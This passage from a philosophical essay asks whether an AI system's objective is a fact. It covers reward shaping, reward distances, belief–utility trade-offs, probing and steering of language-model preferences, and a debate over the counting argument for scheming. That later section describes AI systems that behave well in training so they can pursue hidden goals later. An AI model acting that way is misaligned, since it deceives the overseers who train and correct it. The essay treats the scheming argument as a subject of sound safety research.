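There is therefore no fact about which of the two learned reward functions is closer to the truth until someone chooses the weights. The choice need not be arbitrary. An engineer who expects the system to choose mostly between A and B has a good reason to use the second row, but that reason comes from the engineer's purposes, not from the reward functions.

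In 2023, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances between reward functions in a known environment that limits how much such choices can matter. Each distance puts the reward functions into a canonical form that removes shaping and successor redistribution, rescales them to a standard size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proved that a STARC distance bounds the worst possible regret from above and below, so a large distance means that optimising the wrong reward function could do serious harm. They also proved that any two distances with these guarantees agree up to constant factors.

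This result helps structural realists. The choice of STARC distance doesn't affect whether the distance between two reward functions is zero, or its rough size. It does affect the exact value, and it may affect the order of two candidates at similar distances.

EPIC and STARC also give different results for the chute that drops parcels into two bins at random. STARC gives a distance of zero between a reward function that assigns 1 to each bin and one that assigns 100 to the first and −98 to the second, because the two differ only by successor redistribution. EPIC gives a positive distance because it doesn't take the chute's odds into account. Both results are correct, since STARC ignores differences that are harmless in this particular warehouse, while EPIC ignores only those that would be harmless in any warehouse.

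### How far the physics carries over

The mathematical part of the analogy with physics is sound, because in both fields the added terms cancel along a path. When Jenner and colleagues let the potential depend on time, as physicists do, they rediscovered the time-dependent shaping that Devlin and Kudenko had found in 2012, but the stronger converse was new.

Shaping also avoids the difficulty that Read and Møller-Nielsen raised about defining symmetry through observation. It is defined by a formula that doesn't mention behaviour, and a separate proof shows that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Optimality-preserving transformations, by contrast, keep the same actions optimal by definition, so inferring from them that only optimal actions are real would be circular.

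Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the comparison are looser. Time is continuous in classical mechanics but usually comes in steps in reinforcement learning, so some of the central equations of mechanics don't carry over easily. Classical mechanics is also deterministic, whereas a robot maximises an expected return. Walking back along a path reverses the sign of the work done by a force, but the reward for a step back need not be related to the reward for the step forwards. This is partly why Jenner and colleagues had to define curl on diamonds instead of the triangles that mathematicians usually use on graphs.

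The most important difference is that shaping can be detected. Under Newton's laws, absolute velocity cannot affect any instrument, but anyone can read the reward function in the training code, and a shaped reward can speed up learning or misdirect it. Even in physics, redundant quantities may be useful. Gomes (2021) argues in *Why gauge?* that physicists need them to connect parts of a larger system, and the physicist Carlo Rovelli has made a similar argument.

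The physics therefore supports calling shaping a redundancy when the evidence is the finished behaviour of a system that plans perfectly. But a structural realist also believes in inner states, and researchers might detect them. Two networks could behave identically in every environment while only one computes the shaped reward. The difference between the two reward functions would then be a fact about the networks.

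## The view that an objective is an inner state that causes behaviour

Realists about objectives think that an objective is something inside a system that drives its choices, and that the choices are evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. They think two networks could behave identically but value different things, for example if only one of them computes a shaped reward.

Structural realism is one form of this view. Realists disagree about how much two descriptions can differ and still describe the same inner state. Philosophers have examined this question most carefully for beliefs, where the problem has the same structure as it does for utilities.

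### Leonard and Maurice

*Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda, 2000) describes two people who make the same choices but seem to have different beliefs. Leonard's degrees of belief are ordinary probabilities between 0 and 1. Maurice rates how believable things are from 1 to 10, and his rating is always 9 times Leonard's probability, plus 1.

Suppose each of them can go for a walk, which has utility 20 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, or visit a museum, which has utility 17 in any weather. Leonard gives dry weather a probability of 0.9. He multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results, which gives 18 for the walk and 17 for the museum, so he goes for the walk.

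Maurice's numbers are 9.1 for dry weather and 1.9 for rain. If he used Leonard's rule, the walk would be worth 182 and the museum 187, and he would go to the museum. But Maurice has his own rule. For each kind of weather he multiplies believability by utility and then subtracts the utility:

- walk: (9.1 × 20 − 20) + (1.9 × 0 − 0) = 162
- museum: (9.1 × 17 − 17) + (1.9 × 17 − 17) = 153

These totals are nine times Leonard's. The same is true for every other choice, so the two men never choose differently.

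A constructivist sees only a difference in notation between Leonard's numbers and Maurice's. A realist has to decide which numbers describe Maurice's beliefs correctly, and the decision matters to anyone who thinks that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability. Maurice's numbers for dry weather and rain add up to 11, although he gives only 10 to a certainty. If his numbers describe his beliefs correctly and Leonard's don't, then his beliefs break those laws, even though none of his choices will show it.

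### Six descriptions of the same choices

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott extends the example with six ways of representing one agent's preferences and four views about which of them are equivalent. The table shows how these apply to the walk and the museum.

| Description | Dry | Rain | Walk | Museum | Who counts it as the same as Leonard's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
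| Probabilities (Leonard) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18 | 17 | Everyone |
| Scalar: 10 × probability | 9 | 1 | 180 | 170 | Scalar realists, structural realists, constructivists |
| Affine: 9 × probability + 1 (Maurice) | 9.1 | 1.9 | 162 | 153 | Structural realists, constructivists |
| Exponential: 10 to the power of the probability | 7.94 | 1.26 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | Structural realists, constructivists |
| Rank-dependent: other probabilities plus an attitude to risk | 0.8 | 0.2 | 18 | 17 | Constructivists |
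| State-dependent: other probabilities plus utilities that vary with the weather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 17 | Constructivists |

In the exponential version, the agent raises each belief number to the power of the utility and multiplies the results, so the walk is worth 7.94²⁰ × 1.26⁰, or 10¹⁸. The rank-dependent agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds the possible gain, multiplied by a weight that reflects both its confidence and its attitude to risk. It is 80% confident of dry weather but gives it a weight of 0.9, so the walk is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

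Numerical realists, who accept only the first row, think that just one set of numbers can correctly represent a person's beliefs. Hardly anyone holds this view about utilities, but Elliott thinks it underlies a common way of talking about beliefs. The philosopher Alan Hájek, for instance, answered Zynda by pointing out that numbers like Maurice's are by definition not probabilities. Elliott replies that beliefs aren't probabilities either, because probabilities are numbers and beliefs are probably patterns of connections in the brain. Two kinds of number may represent the same pattern.

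Scalar realists allow a change of unit. If Leonard multiplies all his probabilities by 10 and keeps his rule, every total becomes ten times as large, but his choices stay the same. Schwarz's textbook similarly suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is a convention, and that it is hard to say what would be irrational about believing something to degree 7 until we know what that would mean. Scalar realists allow no other changes, because Maurice's numbers lead to the wrong choice under Leonard's rule.

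Structural realists think it's a mistake to change the numbers without changing the rule to match. Elliott compares this to Hooke's law, under which the force needed to stretch a spring is the spring's stiffness times the distance. A spring with a stiffness of 3 newtons per metre needs 6 newtons for a stretch of 2 metres. Suppose we record each distance as 10 to the power of the number of metres, so that 2 metres becomes 100 and no stretch becomes 1. The old formula would then assign a force of 3 newtons to an unstretched spring. But if we record forces in the same way, the law becomes "force equals distance to the power of stiffness", and 100³ is 10⁶, which stands for 6 newtons. The rewritten law describes the same spring. Likewise, Maurice's rule is what Leonard's rule becomes when we write beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10.

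### A test for sameness

If any change of numbers were acceptable as long as some new rule restored the choices, structural realism would collapse into constructivism. Elliott therefore compares whole theories of how minds produce preferences, and not just two descriptions of one person. In the simplest case, two theories say the same thing if they meet these conditions:

- A fixed rule converts each number for a belief in one theory into a number for a belief in the other, whatever the belief is about. Another fixed rule does the same for utilities.
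- Beliefs and utilities are independent in both theories, so that any beliefs can go with any utilities.
- Converting the numbers never changes the preferences that follow from them.

Leonard's and Maurice's theories pass the test. The rule "multiply by 9 and add 1" works for beliefs about any subject, utilities stay the same, and the choices match for every combination of beliefs and utilities the two men might have had.

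The rank-dependent theory has an extra part, the attitude to risk. On the usual reading, Leonard's attitude is neutral, while the agent who is 80% confident of dry weather has one that makes up for the lower confidence. If we reset that agent's attitude to neutral and changed nothing else, the walk would be worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, less than the museum, and the agent would stay indoors. Resetting Leonard's attitude would change nothing, because it is already neutral. So two agents who make all the same choices may still respond differently when someone changes one part of them, and a realist can point to this when asked what the hidden difference amounts to.

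The test still requires some judgement. Elliott allows another reading of the rank-dependent theory, in which Leonard's probability represents two components, confidence and attitude to risk, as one thing. The theory then describes in more detail how an agent might come to have Leonard's probabilities. Both readings fit the mathematics, as do some artificial ones that Elliott dismisses as nonsense, so choosing among them requires knowing how the agent works inside.

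Zynda drew a more modest conclusion from Leonard and Maurice. On Zynda's "weak realism", the real features of a belief are at most those shared by all possible descriptions, which seems to leave only how a person ranks different things by confidence. Elliott objects that this standard counts too little as real. When we lay rods end to end, their lengths add on the ordinary scale but multiply on an exponential one. Addition is therefore not common to both scales, but it is still a fact that one rod is as long as two others together. Elliott also rejects Zynda's view that probabilities and utilities are just a device for interpreting preferences.

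Elliott doesn't discuss rewards, but the test can be applied to potential shaping. In the two-route task, potentials of 2 at A and 10 at B changed the three rewards by −2, 7 and −10. No fixed rule for converting one number into another could do this for every reward function, so the original and shaped rewards fail the test. The returns from A pass because shaping lowers both by 2, which only moves the zero. So whether shaping changes a system's objective, in the realist's sense, depends on what the system computes internally. If it evaluates whole courses of events, the original and shaped versions are the same objective in two notations. If it computes a reward for each step, they are different inner states that lead to the same best behaviour.

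### Decoding a map from a network

Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network far more easily than the inside of a brain. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. In one case, a network had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and probes on its activations identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%.

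Philosophers who think that minds contain representations usually ask for more than this. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish several conditions, including that an inner state carries information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and that it helps to cause the system's behaviour. A successful probe is evidence only for the first, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

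Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for information that could explain a model's mistakes. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on text grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. It made the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

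But its behaviour left some doubt about what it was pursuing. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Any wrong move is also ambiguous, because the model might not be aiming for the goal square, or might be aiming for it but be mistaken about where things are.

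To separate these possibilities, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The resulting maps were rough, with about 70% of squares correct and the model and the goal placed, on average, within two squares of their true positions. When the researchers checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against these maps, an average of 58% were right, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid.

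Realists hope for this kind of result, since the inner evidence bears on a question that the moves alone can't settle. But it isn't conclusive, because a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right by chance. The 58% needs to be compared with the figure for such maps. Over all moves, right and wrong, the model's behaviour fitted the decoded maps less well than the real grids, at about 83% against 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which picks a single most likely square for the goal and for the model. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions, the fit rose above that for the real grid, though a more lenient standard was bound to raise it.

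Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the map using activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on a slightly different input, here a grid with the goal or the model in another square. If the decoded map guides the model, the model should now head for the new position. Patching one layer at a time, at the places where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. They conclude that a causal link between the map and the behaviour has yet to be shown.

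Even with such a link, the map would mainly be evidence about the model's beliefs. The prompt supplied the goal, and the probes found where the model represented the goal as being, but they did not measure any desire to reach it.

### Decoding and changing preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the activations of language models. They gave two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let them choose which to complete. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations as it read the task. A linear probe amounts to a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a task's activations lie in that direction, the higher the predicted utility.

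The predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They remained good for whole topics that Gilg and colleagues had left out of the training. A probe might make such predictions by recognising what a task is about, if the model tends to choose mathematics, say, and avoid insults. To test this, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a network that represents the content of a text but makes no choices, and its predictions were worse.

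Changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same gives a better test. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks and wrote a harmless version of each. When Gemma acted as its usual helpful assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions an average of 4.5 points lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.2 points higher. The probe on the text encoder still scored them lower, although its input also included the prompt.

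The researchers also intervened while Gemma was reading a pair of tasks, adding the preference direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it for the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, Gemma chose the first task from 1% to 99% of the time, even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

On Qwen, the same kind of intervention produced no comparable swing. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, so accurate decoding evidently doesn't guarantee that the decoded direction controls anything. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network, may interfere with their method. Or the probe may have found a by-product of Qwen's preferences rather than their cause. Even within Gemma, decoding and intervention worked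 best at different layers.

Intervention also has limits as evidence. Pushing the hands of a clock changes the time it shows, but the hands don't drive the clock. Similarly, adding the direction to Gemma's activations shows that the model's choices can depend on it, but not that they normally do. The Gemma result is still much stronger evidence than decoding alone, because the direction predicts choices, changes along with them and can be used to control them.

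It is less clear what the direction represents. It also separates true statements from false ones, which suggests that it tracks something broader than preference, perhaps whatever the current character would endorse. Gilg and colleagues also found several directions at right angles to one another that predict preferences on similar tasks, and they claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique. When they left one source of tasks out of the training, the new direction was sometimes as much as 45 degrees from the old one, although the utilities had hardly changed. Someone looking for a single inner utility to settle what a model's objective is may therefore find several.

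Finding an inner cause doesn't make the zero of the utility scale a fact about Gemma, either. If the researchers had added 100 to all the fitted utilities, the probe would have had the same direction and a different constant term.

The direction also complicates the claim that "the model" has preferences. The utilities of the evil character and the assistant have a correlation of −0.15, but the probe trained on the assistant still predicts the evil character's utilities with a modest correlation of 0.24. The same intervention controls the choices of all six prompted characters that Gilg and colleagues tested, and in open-ended conversations it made the evil character more evil. So the characters share part of the mechanism but have different preferences, and the researchers found no clear sign of a single underlying set. But when they trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, instead of prompting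 it to play one, the assistant's probe predicted essentially nothing about the sadist's preferences.

Probe accuracy can also fall when controls are tightened. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained small networks to predict from a language model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. An earlier version of the paper reported 95% accuracy, but stricter controls lowered this to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study concerns people's preferences, not the model's own, but the same kinds of error can inflate the measured accuracy of any probe.

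### Counting possible goals

If an objective is an inner state that behaviour doesn't fully reveal, engineers who train a system to behave well can't be sure they have given it a good objective. Some researchers worry that an AI system with quite different goals might behave well during training in order to pursue them later, which they call scheming. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for taking this worry seriously. A system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, since behaving well until training ends would help it achieve almost any goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

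Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to an absurd result elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a network to add numbers of up to four digits by showing it 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems, so an enormous number of functions get those 992 right, and nearly all of them get nearly everything else wrong. Counting these functions would lead us to expect the network to memorise its training problems and fail on new ones, but networks trained this way learn to add. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, so such networks are possible, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

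Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The warehouse robot might be pursuing either the dock or the painted lane. If we list those as two goals, each gets a probability of one half. But if we count following a lane of each of nine colours as a separate goal, the dock gets one tenth. Treating every shaped version of a reward as a separate goal would make the list infinite. To count goals, we first need to say which descriptions are of the same goal, and the views of what an objective is disagree about that.

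*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we describe the process that produces the line.

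### Replies to the objection

The main reply is that Belrose and Pope count functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters. A simple function such as addition corresponds to many more parameter settings than a messy one, so if we count settings, or weight each function by its simplicity, we should expect networks to learn to add. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the count still favours schemers. A program that must pursue helpfulness needs that goal written into it, whereas a program that could pursue any goal can leave it unspecified and use whatever happens to be there. Byrnes accepts that scheming takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its false story, and that this weighs somewhat against scheming.

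Another commenter asks why counting is still needed if simplicity provides the weights, and gives a counterexample. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, much as the warehouse robot may have learned to follow the lane. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. The system then learned the intended goal, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels.

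A similar point comes up in the discussion of the LessWrong post. One reader replies that friendly goals would occupy only a tiny share of almost any space of goals, so the choice of space hardly matters. The author answers that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. The author supposes that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet most of the clever animals we know have legs, because evolution favours them. The author concludes that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the counting reflects how training works.

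This conclusion seems right. The replies do answer the comparison with addition, because a sensible count predicts that networks learn to add. But the argument then depends on how the count weights different goals, and nobody has worked out the weights that real training gives them.

### Goals as causes or as patterns

Belrose and Pope's essay also argues against realism itself. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed rescuing the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. On this proposal, if a system's goals explain its behaviour, we may count goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental in this way. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a trained system has a collection of habits that different situations set off, and that talk of goals is a way of classifying the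 resulting behaviour. Belrose later explained that the essay offers the argument against realism as a fallback. Anyone who rejects the principle of indifference can reject the counting argument without taking a side on realism.

They criticise a strong form of goal realism, in which a "goal slot" holds the goal and a separate engine works out how to achieve it. One could then replace the goal, and the engine would smoothly pursue the new one. They argue that training is unlikely to produce this arrangement, because an engine able to serve any goal has to maintain abilities that the current goal never needs. A network usually does better if training shapes all of it for its actual tasks.

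But realists don't need a slot for the objective. Elliott's realism requires inner states that help cause preferences, and those could be spread across a whole network. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma that controls choices between very different kinds of tasks, which we wouldn't expect if Gemma had only a collection of unrelated habits. The direction isn't a slot, though, because what it favours changes with the character Gemma is playing.

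Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals have precise contents. Their example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, natural selection doesn't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead conclude that the question has no precise answer, because we derive descriptions of the frog's aim from regularities in its behaviour. A moderate realist could agree that the frog's aim is vague and still say that something in the frog makes it snap. Studying how its eyes and brain respond to dots would also narrow down the possible aims, even if it didn't leave exactly one.

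In a footnote they argue that behaviour is more basic than goals, because a goal can't change unless behaviour changes in some possible scenario. They add that a change of goal would have no practical consequences if it never showed in any scenario. A realist can accept this if the scenarios include changes to the system itself, such as resetting an agent's attitude to risk, since engineers edit and retrain networks all the time.

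Belrose and Pope's most concrete example is an imaginary hospital planning system with an explicit inner objective. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier trained on past cases estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope point out that we wouldn't describe this system as determined to avoid lawsuits. If it had more proposals to choose from, it would exploit the classifier's flaws rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. For example, it could pick a plan in which the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate.

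The example shows that the label on an inner component can mislead, but examining the component can still help predict behaviour. Someone who watched the system choose among ten plans might have thought it was trying to arrange good operations. Examining the classifier would have given them a better chance of foreseeing the endless cleaning, because the classifier's flawed score drives the choice. But the choice also depends on which plans the language model proposes, so the same classifier attached to a different planner could produce quite different behaviour.

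## Whether values can be separated from beliefs and from ways of planning

Two systems can value different things and still behave identically, because a difference in their beliefs or planning can offset the difference in their values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided having to infer beliefs by telling the agent the odds of every lottery. A robot deciding whether to carry a parcel across an open yard is not told the chance of rain, so anyone who infers its utilities from its route must also infer its beliefs about the weather from the same choices.

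### Expecting rain or caring about it

Suppose the yard is the quick way but rain ruins the parcel there, while the tunnel is slower and always dry. Here are two descriptions of the same robot:

| Description | Probability of rain | Yard, dry | Yard, rain | Tunnel, dry | Tunnel, rain | Expected utility, yard | Expected utility, tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain likely | 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
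| Rain unlikely | 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4.5 | 6 |

The "rain unlikely" description halves the probability of rain and doubles every utility in rain. It also raises the probability of dry weather from 0.5 to 0.75, so it multiplies every utility in dry weather by two thirds. Expected utility depends only on each probability multiplied by the matching utility, and these products are the same in both rows. The descriptions therefore agree about these two routes and any other option whose result depends on the weather. But the "rain unlikely" description has the robot value a tunnel delivery three times as much on a wet day, while the other has it value that delivery equally in all weather. Economists call a utility that varies like this state-dependent.

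Watching how the robot reacts to forecasts doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart. Suppose it receives a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. The probability of rain rises to 0.8 in the first description and 0.57 in the second. The yard and the tunnel are worth 1.8 and 6 in the first, and 2.57 and 8.57 in the second. Both values are 1.43 times as large in the second description, so the robot still prefers the tunnel by the same relative margin.

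Traders often use this freedom to price financial contracts. They work with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which overstate the chance of bad times so that a dollar can be treated as worth the same in good times and bad.

### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known example of the problem comes from a letter from the mathematician Robert Aumann to Savage. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it into four cases. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so she has a decision theorist offer him bets on the result. In three cases he thinks the chance of success is one in two, and in the fourth, where he would turn ascetic, he thinks it is two in three.

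If her death would make him more cautious about money, his preference between bets changes with the stakes. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event that has a 1 in 10 probability and can only happen if she survives than bet on her death. With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death. No single set of probabilities explains both choices under Savage's method, so the decision theorist at least knows that something is wrong. The theorist would also know this if her death would turn him into an ascetic who wants as little money as possible.

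Two other reactions to her death would distort the probabilities inferred from his choices without violating any of Savage's conditions. If he would be so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would never stake anything on her death, and by Savage's method he would count as certain that she will live. If he would enjoy everything half as much, he would bet as if her chances of survival were two in three.

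Savage's method separates beliefs from values in a single way by treating each prize as equally good in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a "tacit convention" that the axioms do not imply. The axioms guarantee that some utility function with this property fits the agent's choices, but not that it is the agent's actual utility function.

In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed with an example about currencies that even the convention is ambiguous. In a simplified version, a dollar buys one euro in state A and two euros in state B, and someone is indifferent between getting a dollar if A happens and a dollar if B happens. If dollars are equally valuable to this person in both states, they must think A and B are equally likely. If euros are equally valuable in both states, a dollar is worth twice as much in B, so they must think A has a probability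 of two thirds. The probabilities are determined once we choose which currency's value to hold constant, but we can't determine the right currency from the person's choices.

### What could fix the split

Savage himself replied by describing outcomes more fully. Instead of "$50", the prize would be "$50 and the operation has failed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates a problem with this using a choice of drinks. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that provides lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. The more fully we describe the outcomes, the more of these impossible options the agent has to rank.

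Another approach is to ask the agent different questions. In the parcel example, we could ask whether the robot prefers "it is raining and a parcel arrives through the tunnel" to "it is dry and a parcel arrives through the tunnel". It should be indifferent if its utilities are 6 and 6, and prefer the first if they are 12 and 4. We can also ask it to rank lotteries over combinations of weather and result, stating the odds in the question so that its own beliefs about rain play no part. Its answers give the utilities, and its ordinary choices give the products of probability and utility, such as 3 for a tunnel delivery in rain. Dividing that product by the utility gives the robot's probability of rain, which is 0.5 if the utility is 6 and 0.25 if it is 12.

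Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, built a theory of this kind by requiring an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical set of odds. The theory can't determine the probabilities of states where the agent finds all prizes equally good. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* derives probabilities together with state-dependent utilities, but again the probabilities are unique only if those states are excluded. So neither theory would reveal the devastated Mr Smith's estimate of his wife's chances.

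The method's drawback is that these questions are not about choices, since nobody can offer the robot a choice between rain and dry weather. Baccelli adds that comparing lotteries with different odds of rain requires an agent to compare what it would get while holding one belief with what it would get while holding another, but an agent only ever acts on the beliefs it has. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. This is a serious problem for attempts to define beliefs and desires by what an agent would choose.

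Choices would reveal more if the agent could influence the state. If a robot could make it rain, how much it gave up to do so would show whether it preferred tunnel deliveries on wet days. But influence also creates a problem. An archer who stands to win $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose, in which case his bets don't show how good he thinks his aim is. And in many cases, including Mr Smith's, the agent has no influence over the state.

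### Turning probability into desirability

State-dependent utility changes the probabilities of states but keeps them separate from the agent's own acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without this separation, and it allows a stranger exchange between beliefs and values. In his theory, the agent has a probability and a desirability for every proposition, including propositions about what it will do. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true.

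Suppose an agent can take a left path or a right path in a world that is equally likely to be Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city with a desirability of 1 and the right path to bandits at −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village at 0.5 and the left path to a swamp at −0.5. The agent is undecided and gives each path a probability of one half, whichever world it is in.

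Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability, and Q is their product. If two propositions can't both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities, and its Q is the sum of their Qs. We can therefore draw each proposition as an arrow on a graph, with P as the horizontal distance and Q as the vertical distance. The arrow's slope, Q divided by P, is the proposition's desirability, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slopes.

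Turning the whole graph anticlockwise by 30 degrees keeps the arrows in the same order of steepness, as long as no arrow reaches the vertical. But each arrow's horizontal distance and slope change, and so do the probability and desirability they represent. This is called Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, after Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The new probabilities in the table have been rescaled to add up to 1.

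| Proposition | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Go left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Go right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

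Going left is better in both descriptions, but the rotation changes how the agent's beliefs about its path relate to its beliefs about the world. Before the rotation, the agent's path was no evidence about which world it was in. After the rotation, going left is evidence for Right World, because the probability of Left World is about 25% if the agent goes left and 69% if it goes right. The rotation also makes the swamp mildly desirable.

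Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's theorem on how far this freedom extends. With U for desirability, two descriptions represent the same preferences exactly when:

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

P′ = P × (cU + d)

Here a, b, c and d are constants, and ad − bc must be positive. The factor cU + d must be positive for every proposition, so that no probability is zero or negative, and it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true. In the example, a and d are 1, b is 0.577 and c is −0.577. When c is 0, the formula reduces to a positive affine transformation and the probabilities stay the same.

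This change preserves much less than a change of zero and unit does. The ratio of the desirability gap between city and village to the gap between village and swamp rises from one half to about one and a half. So on Jeffrey's theory, even ratios of differences are conventional. The change does preserve a more complicated ratio involving four desirabilities, which mathematicians call the cross-ratio. If we multiply the gap between city and swamp by the gap between village and bandits, then divide by the gap between city and bandits and by the gap between village and swamp, we get 1.125 before and after the rotation.

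### When the freedom disappears

Probabilities must stay positive, which limits the rotation. In the example, a proposition with a desirability above 1.73 would get a negative probability, because 1 − 0.577U would be less than zero. If the agent's desirabilities have no upper limit, c can't be negative, since some proposition would always be desirable enough to get a negative probability. If they have no lower limit, c can't be positive. If they have neither limit, c must be 0, so the probabilities are unique and desirability is again measured on an interval scale. Bolker gives a geometric version of the condition in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. Any mixture of P and Q that is positive for every proposition can serve as the agent's probabilities, so the probabilities are unique only if all such mixtures are multiples of one another.

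It is hard to know whether a given agent meets this condition. Broome notes that a suitable choice of constants always turns a scale that is unbounded in only one direction into a bounded one, so that kind of unboundedness may be a product of the description. Broome also says it is unclear what feature of an agent's preferences would make them unbounded in both directions.

Savage's theory doesn't allow the rotation, because its states don't depend on the agent's acts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's doesn't either, because the agent has to rank lotteries with any odds. For example, it has to compare the village for certain with a lottery that gives a 75% chance of the city and a 25% chance of the bandits. Before the rotation these are equally good, but after it the lottery is worth 2.73 and the village 1.51. One could fairly object that the rotation is possible only because we asked the agent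 too few questions.

Defenders of the rotation reply that these theories rule it out by assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports them on one point, which is that Savage wanted to derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but his setup requires us to know already which states the agent believes are independent of its acts. Broome makes a similar point about lotteries, which may be causally impossible. For example, a coin toss can't decide tomorrow's weather, so an agent that ranks a lottery in which it does has to imagine a world that works differently from the one it believes in.

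The objection still seems stronger for most AI systems. Engineers can actually give a robot a choice with 75% odds in a simulator, and its answer rules out the rotation as long as it believes the odds. Checking that it believes them requires evidence about its beliefs that doesn't come from its choices, which Mr Smith's bets couldn't provide either.

### A planner for every reward

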